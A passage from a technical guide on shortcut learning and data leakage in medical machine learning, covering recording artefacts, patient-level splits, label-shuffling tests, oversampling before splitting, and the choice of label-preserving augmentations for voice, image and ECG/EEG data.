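In MDVR-KCL, by contrast, silence alone gave scores between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, and the full recording did better with every feature set. After noise removal, one feature set gave a score of 0.87 from silence, but the other two gave 0.60 and 0.54, and there were only about seven test speakers.

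In Neurovoz, silence scored 0.65 to 0.71 before noise removal and 0.48 to 0.62 after, while the score for the full recording stayed about the same. One would expect this pattern if background noise differed between the groups, although everyone was reportedly recorded in the same room with the same equipment. With only 22 test speakers, this is weak evidence. The first-second test adds little here because only 10% of these recordings begin with a speech-free second, compared with 85% in TORGO.

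The UCLASS result probably holds. The classifier could predict the recording site from silence with all three feature sets, scoring up to 0.89, and all three scores fell after the researchers removed noise. The researchers do not report the number of recordings per site, so the trivial baseline is unknown. The result also concerns only whether the site is audible. Whether the site would help predict a diagnosis depends on how diagnoses were distributed across sites.

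The TORGO experiments also show why evening out the volume may not be enough. Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness influenced the predictions most, so they rescaled every recording to the same average power. The score then went from 0.90 to 0.92 on silence and from 0.82 to 0.83 on the full recording. Three test speakers are too few for fine comparisons, but rescaling didn't help because it multiplies speech and noise by the same factor. This leaves their ratio unchanged, and that ratio differs between patients and controls in TORGO.

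Noise removal could create a new difference between the groups. The software that both this study and the Pitt study used estimates a noise level for each frequency band and mutes whatever falls below it. If one group's recordings are noisier, the software will also remove more of that group's quiet speech. A developer should therefore repeat the silence test after cleaning, because a good score on the cleaned speech does not prove that the artefact has gone.

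### Match the participants

The choice of participants can also introduce an artefact. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from 67,842 people in the UK who had taken a PCR test for the virus. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.85, in line with the optimistic results of earlier studies. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age and gender with the same self-reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.62, losing about two-thirds of its margin over guessing.

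People with symptoms were more likely to be both infected and in the part of the study that recruited through testing services. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising anyone with a cough, whatever the cause. Coughing is a real effect of COVID-19, so matching on symptoms removes some genuine signal along with the confounding. Even so, the classifier did no better than asking people about their symptoms.

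Matching needs enough people in every combination of label and artefact. In the running example, ten of the 100 speakers break the microphone pattern. If each is paired with someone from the other group who used the same kind of microphone, 20 speakers remain. Microphone type would not bias a test on those 20, but the result would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Backgrounds and edges in medical images

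During the pandemic, many developers combined chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection with X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that models trained on such mixtures did very well on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions highlighted image borders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Because an image's collection almost determined its label, a model could predict the label from any mark typical of one collection.

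For imaging, the equivalent of the silence test is to hide the lungs in each image. A classifier that performs just as well without them can't be relying on signs of pneumonia. Jouaiti and Ma cite a 2024 study by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 classifiers performed equally well with the lung regions hidden.

Artefacts can also come from the researchers' own software. Most brain MRI studies use skull-stripping, in which a program outlines the brain and blanks out everything else. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested its effect using 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 controls of similar age and sex. They kept each person's scans on one side of the split and trained up to 30 networks for each version of the images.

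The networks averaged 71% accuracy on scans with the skull and 82% on scans without it. Tinauer and colleagues then reduced each scan to pure black and white, which removed the texture of the brain tissue and kept only shapes. Accuracy on the skull-stripped scans stayed between 78% and 82%, depending on the brightness threshold. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks' predictions highlighted the outline of the brain, much of which the skull-stripping program had created. They conclude that the networks had learned a shortcut.

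The experiment makes it unlikely that the networks needed the texture of grey and white matter. It is harder to say whether the outline is a shortcut, because the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and a smaller outline is legitimate evidence. The 2025 study *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* found a similar gain in accuracy after skull-stripping, from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributed it to the removal of irrelevant tissue, but reliance on the outline could also raise accuracy.

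There are still good reasons to distrust the outline. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022) points out that skull-stripping adds edges that were not in the scan, and that skull-stripping programs can work differently on different groups of patients. *An Unexpected Confounder* reports that networks use brain shape when classifying scans by the database they came from. A direct test would be to train a network on scans stripped with one program and test it on the same people's scans stripped with another. If the network had learned to recognise shrinkage, its accuracy should hardly change.

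### A tool that ranks the suspects

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT to help developers decide which of a dataset's recorded attributes to worry about. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool scores each attribute on two scales.

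Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. If *A* is the attribute and *Y* the label, it is their mutual information,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*(*Y* | *A*) the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT also corrects for agreement by chance. In the running example, the diagnosis of a random speaker has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing the microphone reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the uncorrected utility is 0.53.

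Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the data. G-AUDIT divides the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and applies it to the part left out. It repeats this for every part, then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

When a disease affects the data, as when it changes a patient's voice, a model might predict which microphone was used by detecting the illness. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains separate models for patients and controls, so that the diagnosis cannot help predict the microphone. It does not separate the groups when the label depends on the data, for example when annotators label a text after reading it, because splitting by label could then create a false association.

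Drenkow and colleagues first applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. The most concerning attributes were the year and the original image's height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the models must have recognised the original size from other traces, probably left by the camera or clinic. ICT Health describes how this could happen with two clinics, one of which treats mostly high-risk patients, uses a different camera and often places a ruler beside the lesion.

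For an attribute with two equally common values, a utility of 0.05 means that it matches the label in about 63% of cases. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers inserted an artificial mark that any model can detect, varied how often it matched the label, and trained a diagnostic model each time. They then tested the models on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities found in the skin images, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This test is deliberately extreme, since real artefacts are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely, but it shows that even a weak association can harm performance.

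In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A missing value can reveal which tests a doctor considered necessary, or which hospital the patient was in. Developers should therefore include missing values in the audit before filling them in or generating new rows.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier version of the tool a fairly demanding test. It compared the tool's warnings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the tool reliably identified artefacts almost invisible to people. However, detectability is less dependable for small datasets. The smallest dataset in the 2025 paper had 5,201 samples. In the running example, the model for patients would have to learn what a phone sounds like from five speakers, and a failure would prove very little. Utility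 needs no training, so it remains usable.

### From a cue in the data to a cue in the model

An audit shows which artefacts a model could learn, but a model trained on the full data may not use them. In the TORGO results, the support vector machine with spectral features scored 88.9% when Schu and colleagues gave it only the pauses. When they trained it on complete recordings, which contained the same pauses, it scored 57.8%, hardly better than the trivial baseline.

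A dataset can pass an audit and still contain artefacts, because G-AUDIT can only test attributes that somebody wrote down. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* warns that differences between recordings may be more noticeable during speech than during pauses, so a model could still use the recording channel even if testing on silence alone gives a score near chance. It recommends either collecting new recordings under strictly controlled conditions or using only transcripts and manually annotated features.

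We would also expect a genuine sign of disease to have high utility and high detectability. The tool can't determine that an irregular border is relevant to cancer and a ruler is not, so Drenkow and colleagues describe its results as hypotheses and leave medical experts to decide which attributes are legitimate.

To test whether a trained model uses a suspected cue, a developer has to change that cue and keep everything else the same. With skin images, a developer could digitally add a ruler to a photograph and see whether the predicted risk goes up. With voices, the most direct method is to record the same person on both microphones at once. Processing one recording to sound like the other takes less work, and the same processing can later be used to vary the recording channel during augmentation.

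In the running example, reporting accuracy separately for the ten exceptional speakers, when they are in the test set, is another check and needs no new data. A model that relies only on the microphone gets all ten wrong, whereas one that recognises the disease with 90% accuracy on any microphone should get about nine right, even though both score 90% overall. With only ten speakers, nine correct is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Recording another 20 controls on the clinic microphone and 20 patients on phones would narrow that range and also weaken the artefact in the training data.

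## Split by patient before augmenting

After identifying a dataset's artefacts, a developer must choose which patients to hold out for testing before creating any synthetic samples. If altered copies of a test patient's recordings end up in the training set, the test no longer measures how well the model performs on new patients.

### The order of the steps

1. Remove duplicate files, then assign each patient to either the training set or the test set. If there are several sites with both patients and controls, hold out whole sites.
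2. Using only the training patients, calculate the averages for scaling the features, fill in missing values and select features.
3. Fit any oversampling method or generator to the training patients only, and add its samples to the training set only.
4. Train the model, then test it on the test patients' original recordings, scaled with the averages from step 2.

The first step is to find duplicates, because public collections often contain the same signal under different names. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* recommends comparing the decoded signals instead of trusting the file names. Without this step, several networks in the study reached an implausible accuracy of 100%.

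Some public datasets cannot be split by patient. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients, but the images are not linked to individual patients. The paper describes a pixel-based search for related images and states that a patient-level split was not possible.

Cross-validation repeats steps 2 to 4 for every fold. With 100 speakers and five folds, the developer holds out 20 speakers at a time, and each time calculates the scaling and trains a new generator on the other 80. To choose a setting, such as the number of synthetic samples, the developer splits those 80 by speaker again and compares the options within them, which is called nested cross-validation. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) also splits speakers into five folds and fits the scaling to each fold's training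 recordings. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes free software that builds such splits and checks finished models for leakage.

Saved results can leak test data into training even when the data is split by patient. *Prompting is not enough* (2026), a study of conversations between doctors and families, left out one patient at a time. In three of 19 folds, the researchers trained a second model on saved predictions that had been influenced by labelled examples from the test patient. Synthetic samples can leak test data in the same way if a developer generates them once and reuses them in every fold.

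### Recognising the speaker instead of the illness

In the running example, suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the 1,000 recordings to the training set, regardless of speaker. Each test recording has nine others by the same speaker, and on average about seven of them are in the training set. The chance that none are is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can therefore score well by recognising each voice and repeating the diagnosis it had in the training set.

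*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people whose walking speeds never change. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model tested on people left out of its training data misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, for an accuracy of about 50%. With ten recordings of each person and a random split, it scores 100%, because it has already learned from the training recordings that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

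They then compared the two kinds of split on real phone-sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. With a patient-level split, the error was 27% when they used only two people, and about 7% when they used all 30 and trained on 29 at a time. With a random split, it was about 2% however many people they included. Everyone did all six activities, so the model could not infer the activity from a person's identity alone. The random split gave a lower error because the model had already trained on each test person's movements.

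Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to check whether splitting by patient or splitting at random gave the more accurate error estimate. Each simulated measurement combined an effect of the disease, a fixed trait of the person, variation between that person's recordings, and noise. They tested the trained models on ten further simulated people to find the true error. The patient-level estimate came close to it, while the random split greatly underestimated it, especially when there were few people.

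In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of speaker overlap in voice recordings while keeping the amount of training data constant. They cut 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ into segments and tested every model on the same 714 segments from 38 speakers. Both training sets had 5,117 segments. One contained none of the test speakers, and in the other, 714 segments came from them. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how often the model trained with overlap correctly identified which of the 38 test speakers was talking, where guessing would give 2.6%.

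| Model | No speaker overlap | Speaker overlap | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.7 | 97.7 | 91.0 |
| Same, trained to suppress speaker cues | 62.4 | 94.8 | 67.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.1 | 76.8 | 95.9 |
| XLS-R with acoustic features, fine-tuned | 58.7 | 67.0 | 4.6 |

Including segments from test speakers in the training data raised the first model's accuracy by 39 percentage points, though they made up only 14% of the training segments. The best of Yeh and colleagues' 12 models reached 70.3% with no speakers shared between the training and test sets. About 70% of the 189 participants were not depressed, so if the test speakers had a similar mix, none of the models clearly beat always predicting "not depressed".

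Yeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the speakers' voices. However, each person gave only one interview, so segments from the same speaker also share a room, a microphone position and a mood. A model could have recognised these features of the session along with the voice. The inflated score is misleading either way, but the experiment does not show how well a model would recognise the same person on another day.

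A random split is sometimes acceptable. Saeb and colleagues point out that a model that tracks one person's symptoms can be trained on that person's earlier recordings, as long as it is tested on later ones. But a model that diagnoses new patients has no earlier recordings of them to learn from.

### The label-shuffling test

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) devised a test that distinguishes a model learning to identify people, which they call identity confounding, from one learning to detect illness. The test works on any dataset with several recordings and one diagnosis per person.

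1. Divide the recordings at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model with the real diagnoses and note its AUC on the test set, *m*₀.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. Each person's recordings all get the same new label, in both sets.
4. Train the model again with the shuffled labels, and measure its AUC against the shuffled labels of the test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say *B* = 1,000, to get the values *m*₁*, …, *m*_B*.

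After shuffling, the labels have nothing to do with the disease. A model can still learn that a particular voice has the label "patient" and recognise that voice in the test set. If the shuffled AUCs centre well above 0.5, the model is identifying people. To find out whether it has learned anything else that goes with the real diagnosis, the developer calculates

*p* = (number of *m*_b* ≥ *m*₀) / *B*

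A small *p* means that the real diagnoses are easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded themselves on their phones. For 22 men who had each made at least 100 voice recordings, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of that distribution, so there was little or no sign that the model had learned about Parkinson's disease. In a screen-tapping task, the model also identified individuals, but the real AUC was in the upper tail, so it had learned something about the diagnosis too.

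The shuffled AUCs were lower in groups of 42 and 240 people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to individuals being harder to identify in a larger group. Group size may not be the only reason, because these groups also included people with as few as 50 and 10 recordings, respectively, which gave the model less data to learn each voice.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little argued that a patient-level split can make a model look worse than it is. If patients are few and differ greatly, the training set may lack the kind of patient who appears in the test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in the mPower data, but it cannot explain an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled labels, where there is no disease to detect. They recommend the patient-level split and suggest recruiting more people if the model has too few to learn from.

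Other researchers have since used the test in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*. Models trained on a random split of movement recordings identified which child had made each one with 100% accuracy. Shuffling the labels among the children again gave accuracies above chance.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, notes that with a patient-level split the shuffled AUCs always centre on 0.5, because no voice is in both the training and test sets. A small *p* with such a split still does not prove that a model detects the disease, because shuffling the diagnoses also breaks their link with the microphone. In the running example, a model that had learned only the microphone rule would also get a small *p*.

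### Oversampling before the split

Leakage can occur even when each patient has only one recording. The Term/Preterm ElectroHysteroGram Database contains 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 went to term and 38 ended early. Many researchers have used the database to predict preterm birth, often with nearly perfect results. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine-learning studies of this database and suspected that 11 had balanced the two groups with artificial samples before splitting the data.

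To make the groups equal, a developer has to add 224 artificial preterm recordings. Since SMOTE makes each one by combining two real recordings, each of the 38 women contributes to about 12. If the developer then splits the data at random, about 85% of the preterm cases in the test set are artificial, and most of them lie close to recordings in the training set. Many of the artificial training recordings also contain information about women in the test set.

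Vandewiele and colleagues first demonstrated the effect with random data. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% positive, so the features carried no information about the labels. Applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 when it was applied after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

They then rebuilt all 11 studies as closely as the descriptions allowed, and came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before the split. The table gives the AUCs for the six studies that reported one for all recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that adds more samples where the rarer class is harder to classify.

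| Classifier and method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Oversampling after split | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
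| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The corrected AUCs for the 11 studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. With 38 preterm cases, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of these models are hard to distinguish from guessing. The rebuilt models may differ slightly from the originals, but Vandewiele and colleagues filled in missing details as favourably as they could, and small differences are very unlikely to explain a drop from 0.99 to 0.54.

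### The error persists in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits still find leakage in a large share of studies, at least in some fields. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In 41 papers, segments from the same person appeared in both training and test sets. In 34, the researchers selected features using the whole dataset. Fourteen papers had both problems, so 61 had at least one. The median accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without.

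Those papers also differed in other ways, so Racz and Csukly ran their own comparison on three public datasets. They included a foundation model pretrained on a large archive of EEG recordings. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 83%, from 98% to 73%, and from 89% to 59% when they split by person instead of by segment, so pretraining on more data does not protect a model's evaluation from leakage. Even with no person in both the training and test sets, selecting features on the whole dataset inflated a simpler model's accuracy by about nine percentage points on average.

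In *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 studies of the same EEG dataset of 88 people, nearly all published in 2024 or 2025. They placed 22 in their weakest category for validity. Some of these may not have had leakage, because a study could also be placed there if its description was too vague to reconstruct what was done. The mean accuracy for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was 90.8% overall and 82.1% in the most rigorous studies.

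Poor reporting limits other audits too. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* could confirm a patient-level split in only four of 16 publications on dental X-rays. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* counted 28 studies that used k-fold cross-validation and only eight that left out one speaker or one recording at a time. K-fold cross-validation can keep all of a speaker's recordings in the same fold, so these counts don't show how many of the 28 studies had leakage.

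Accuracy is usually lower when Parkinson's researchers split recordings by speaker. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* reports 84.7%, and notes that random splits of recordings often give more than 95%. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) describes another voice study, which used nested cross-validation by speaker, oversampled only within the training folds, and reached 83% to 87%.

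Images have the same problem. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites experiments by Yağış and colleagues in which a random split of MRI slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced images in two popular brain-tumour test sets back to a collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. For 95.5% of the traced images in one test set and 100% in the other, the training set contained a slice from the same patient.

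Some studies also still augment before splitting. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) compares earlier studies of one collection of eye photographs. One study expanded 5,318 photographs to 21,272 images before splitting and reported an accuracy of 0.961. Another split first and reported 0.861, but it used only 1,841 hand-picked photographs, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole difference. *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging* (July 2025) presents applying SMOTE before the split as one of two strategies and describes advantages specific to it, though it also names leakage as a risk.

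The risk of leakage is lower in some areas. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of its 91 studies at low risk. Its reviewers had to rely on each study's account of its methods, and Racz and Csukly found that only three of the 95 papers they reviewed had shared any code.

### Generators that have seen the test patients

A generative model can leak test data more subtly than SMOTE. Suppose a developer trains a voice generator on all 100 speakers, then holds out 20 of them and uses the generator to enlarge the training set. The generator may reproduce a held-out patient's voice, labelled "patient". The classifier is then trained and tested on the same voice, although no original recording is in both sets. Even if the generator copies no one, it has learned what ill and healthy people sound like partly from the test speakers.

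Training the generator on a separate hospital's patients avoids this. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on scans from 9,170 patients in Vienna. They then trained a classifier on generated scans and scans from 181 patients in Brescia. Because the generator had not been trained on any Brescia patients, they could use it in all ten cross-validation folds without retraining. They tested the classifier on four other groups of patients. One group came from the same Vienna hospital in later years, so it was not an external test for the generator.

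Haberl and colleagues checked whether the generator had copied any patient's scan by measuring the pixel-by-pixel difference between every generated scan and every scan in its training data. Because this comparison could miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, they also reduced each scan to a set of features and searched for each generated scan's nearest neighbours among the real ones.

A small distance between a generated sample and a training sample is hard to interpret without a comparison, since two healthy people can have very similar scans. A developer can exclude some patients from the generator's training data and compare them with an equally large random group of training patients. For each generated sample, the developer records which group contains its nearest neighbour. If the generator has not memorised its training patients, each group should contain about half of the nearest neighbours.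 If 90% were in the training group, that would be strong evidence of copying. For voice recordings, the distance should come from a speaker-recognition model, because a generator can copy a patient's voice but change the words.

Copies of training patients add little to the training set and may endanger privacy, but only copies of test patients inflate the test score. The nearest-neighbour check can detect these copies, but finding none does not prove that the generator never saw the test patients. A developer who downloads a pretrained generator therefore also needs to know which public datasets it was trained on, in case they include the test patients.

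### More recordings, the same speakers

Splitting by patient keeps memorised voices from inflating the test score, but a large network can still memorise them because augmentation adds recordings without adding speakers. Developers can at least stop the most frequently recorded speakers from dominating training. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* gives each recording a weight proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training recordings from that speaker.

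Augmentation doesn't enlarge the test set either. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) has only six patients and six controls in each of its five test sets. If a model classifies 80% of speakers correctly, its accuracy on 12 speakers has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Pooling all 60 speakers reduces that to about five.

A patient-level split also does not reveal a recording artefact that training and test speakers share, such as the microphone in the running example. Holding out a whole recording condition would expose it, but a model trained only on the phone recordings would learn from just five patients.

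## Choose transformations of real samples

A transformation should change something that will vary when the model is in use but doesn't affect the diagnosis. A developer can start from the audit for artefacts, which covers most of the differences between the training data and the intended setting, and then ask a clinician which signs of the disease each transformation might alter. A transformation unrelated to those differences can still limit overfitting, but it won't prepare the model for a new microphone or scanner.

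### Transformations by data type

| Data | Transformation | What it makes the model less sensitive to | A sign it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Left–right flip | Side of the body, position of markers | A heart on the wrong side |
| | Rotation | Tilt of the patient or camera | Fluid in the chest, which settles to a horizontal line |
| | Crop and zoom | Borders and labels at the edge | A small nodule outside the crop, the true size of a lesion |
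| | Brightness and contrast | Exposure and scanner settings | A faint shadow, tissue density on a CT scan |
| | Stain colour | The laboratory's dyes and slide scanner | Stain strength, when it measures a protein |
| Audio | Added noise | Background and microphone hiss | Breathiness, faint crackles in the lungs |
| | Reverberation | The room | Slurred consonants, the length of pauses |
| | Gain | Distance from the microphone | A weak voice, if all recordings share a fixed level |
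| | Filtering and codec | Microphone and file format | High-frequency breath noise |
| | Pitch shift | Average pitch, a speaker cue | Tremor and instability of the voice |
| | Speed change | The speaker's usual pace | Slow speech, long pauses |
| | Masking a time or frequency band | Any single moment or band | A brief event, such as one crackle |
| ECG, EEG | Slow drift and mains hum | Electrode movement, nearby equipment | A shifted ST segment in a heart attack, slow brain waves |
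| | Amplitude scaling | Electrode contact | High voltage from thickened heart muscle |
| | Time stretch | Heart rate | A long QT interval, a slowed brain rhythm |
| | Reversed polarity | Wrongly connected electrodes | Inverted T waves |
| | Hiding a lead or channel | Loose or missing electrodes | Damage visible in only a few leads |

The strength of a transformation matters as much as its type. The QT interval in an ECG is roughly the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. Cardiologists usually correct it for heart rate by dividing it by the square root of the time between beats, in seconds. Stretching a recording by a factor *s* multiplies both times by *s*, so it multiplies the corrected interval by √*s*. A 10% stretch raises a normal corrected interval of 440 milliseconds to about 461, above the usual limit of about 450 for men. In an EEG, a 20% stretch lowers a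 healthy 9 Hz resting rhythm to 7.5 Hz, which a neurologist would consider slow for an awake adult.

Whether a transformation keeps the label correct also depends on what the label is. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) describes work on speech recognition for people with speech disorders, in which changing the tempo of healthy speech to resemble disordered speech helped more than the reverse. Changing the tempo doesn't change the words, so the transcript stays correct. In a diagnostic dataset, the altered recordings would sound disordered but still be labelled "healthy".

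Pitch shifts need particular care. *Spectro-Image Analysis with Vision Graph Neural Networks and Contrastive Learning*, a study of Parkinson's disease, shifts the pitch of recordings by up to two semitones, or about 12%, citing the irregular pitch and reduced pitch variation of Parkinson's patients. But a constant shift moves the whole voice up or down, so it makes the pitch neither more irregular nor more monotonous. The shift may still be useful because it varies average pitch, which helps to identify a speaker and differs between men and women.

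The software is a more serious concern. Many pitch-shifting programs cut the sound into short overlapping pieces and rejoin them, which can smooth out the tiny irregularities between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next, or add new ones. If these irregularities are the sign of disease, a developer should measure them before and after the pitch shift. The shift is unsuitable if it changes them by as much as they differ between patients and controls.

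Very small changes avoid this problem but probably achieve little. *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification* (2026) changed pitch by 0.6%, about a tenth of a semitone, duration by 5% and volume by one decibel. Changes this small would remove few clinical signs, but the copies also give a model almost no information about other voices or rooms.

### Simulating the recording channel

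In the running example, a perfect simulation of randomly chosen microphones would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to nearly zero if the training set contained only simulated copies. A real simulation, however, adds the simulated microphone's channel on top of the original microphone's.

Suppose that in one frequency band the clinic microphone is *m* decibels louder than the average of the two types, and phones are *m* decibels quieter. The simulation adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation *a*. The band's total level then has a correlation with the diagnosis of

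0.8 / √(1 + *a*²/*m*²)

The correlation is 0.57 when *a* equals *m*, and still 0.25 when *a* is three times *m*. A network can also average many bands. If the simulation changes *k* bands independently, the random changes partly cancel, and the correlation becomes 0.8 / √(1 + *a*²/(*km*²)). For *a* = 2*m*, it is 0.68 with ten bands, compared with 0.36 with one. Random equaliser settings therefore do a poor job of hiding which microphone was used. It works better to record a few people on both microphones at once, measure how the microphones differ across the whole spectrum, and then vary that difference.

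Processing can also leave traces that let a network infer the original microphone. Suppose a developer converts half the clinic recordings to sound like phone recordings, does the reverse for half the phone recordings, and leaves the rest unchanged. A file that sounds like a phone recording but has traces of processing must come from the clinic, so the speaker is a patient nine times out of ten. Passing every recording through the same kind of software, including those that keep their original sound, makes these traces harder to exploit.

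A filter can't restore what a microphone or codec has discarded. If the phones save nothing above 4 kHz, software can remove those frequencies from the clinic recordings but can't recover them in the phone recordings. Similarly, noise is easy to add to a clean recording but hard to remove completely from a noisy one. The safest approach is usually to reduce all recordings to the quality of the worst ones, then vary the channel. The clinic must apply the same frequency limit when it uses the model. This limit discards some information, so if the disease is audible mainly above 4 kHz, the developer needs new recordings instead.

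The developer can check the result by training a model to identify the original microphone from the processed recordings. The study has too few exceptional speakers for this, but the developer can instead use recordings of volunteers made on both microphones, because the same voices appear on each. The volunteers don't need to have the disease.

### Noise that marks one group

Augmenting only one class can create a shortcut in a dataset that had none. Suppose a study has 20 patients and 80 controls with one recording each, and a developer balances the groups by adding three noisy copies of every patient's recording. Now 60 of the 80 patient files have added noise, and none of the 80 control files do. A model that labels noisy files as patients and all others as controls is right for 140 of the 160 files (87.5%), but it would label every clean recording from a new patient as a control.

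*Respiratory Disease Classification Using NMF-Enhanced Log-Mel Spectrograms and Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) used time stretching and pitch shifting to correct a class imbalance, because most of its lung sounds came from people with COPD, a chronic disease that narrows the airways. If the researchers applied these transformations mainly to the rarer classes, traces of the processing would indicate that a sound did not come from a COPD patient. Their stretching factors of 0.7 and 0.9 also change the length of a breath considerably, and a long breath out is a sign of COPD.

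It is safer to draw the rarer class more often during training and give both classes the same transformations, with the same probabilities and settings. Each draw then gets a new random transformation, whatever its label.

Even identical settings can affect patients and controls differently. The schizophrenia study added noise of the same amplitude to every recording it selected. Because some recordings were louder, the ratio of signal to added noise ranged from 11.6 to 37.4 decibels. If patients speak more quietly than controls, this method makes their copies noisier. Choosing the ratio at random from the same range for everyone avoids this, as long as the added noise outweighs any noise already in the recordings.

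### Gains that shrink on new data

In *FunduSegmenter*, Zhao, Mookiah and Trucco (2026) tested three levels of augmentation on photographs of the retina. Their model outlines the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. Doctors compare the two when checking for glaucoma. The "spatial" set contained rotations and flips. The "designed" set added blur, noise, and changes to brightness, contrast and gamma (which alters the mid-tones).

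In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the model within each of five datasets. In another, they divided images from three of these datasets into four groups, trained on three groups and tested on the fourth. The table gives Dice scores (F1 calculated over pixels) as percentages. The last column instead gives the distance between the predicted and true outlines, ignoring the worst 5% of points; lower is better.

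| Augmentation | Dice, same dataset | Dice, new group | Outline error, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.61 | 86.20 | 27.2 |
| Spatial | 90.37 | 86.66 | 23.8 |
| Designed | 90.51 | 86.27 | 24.1 |

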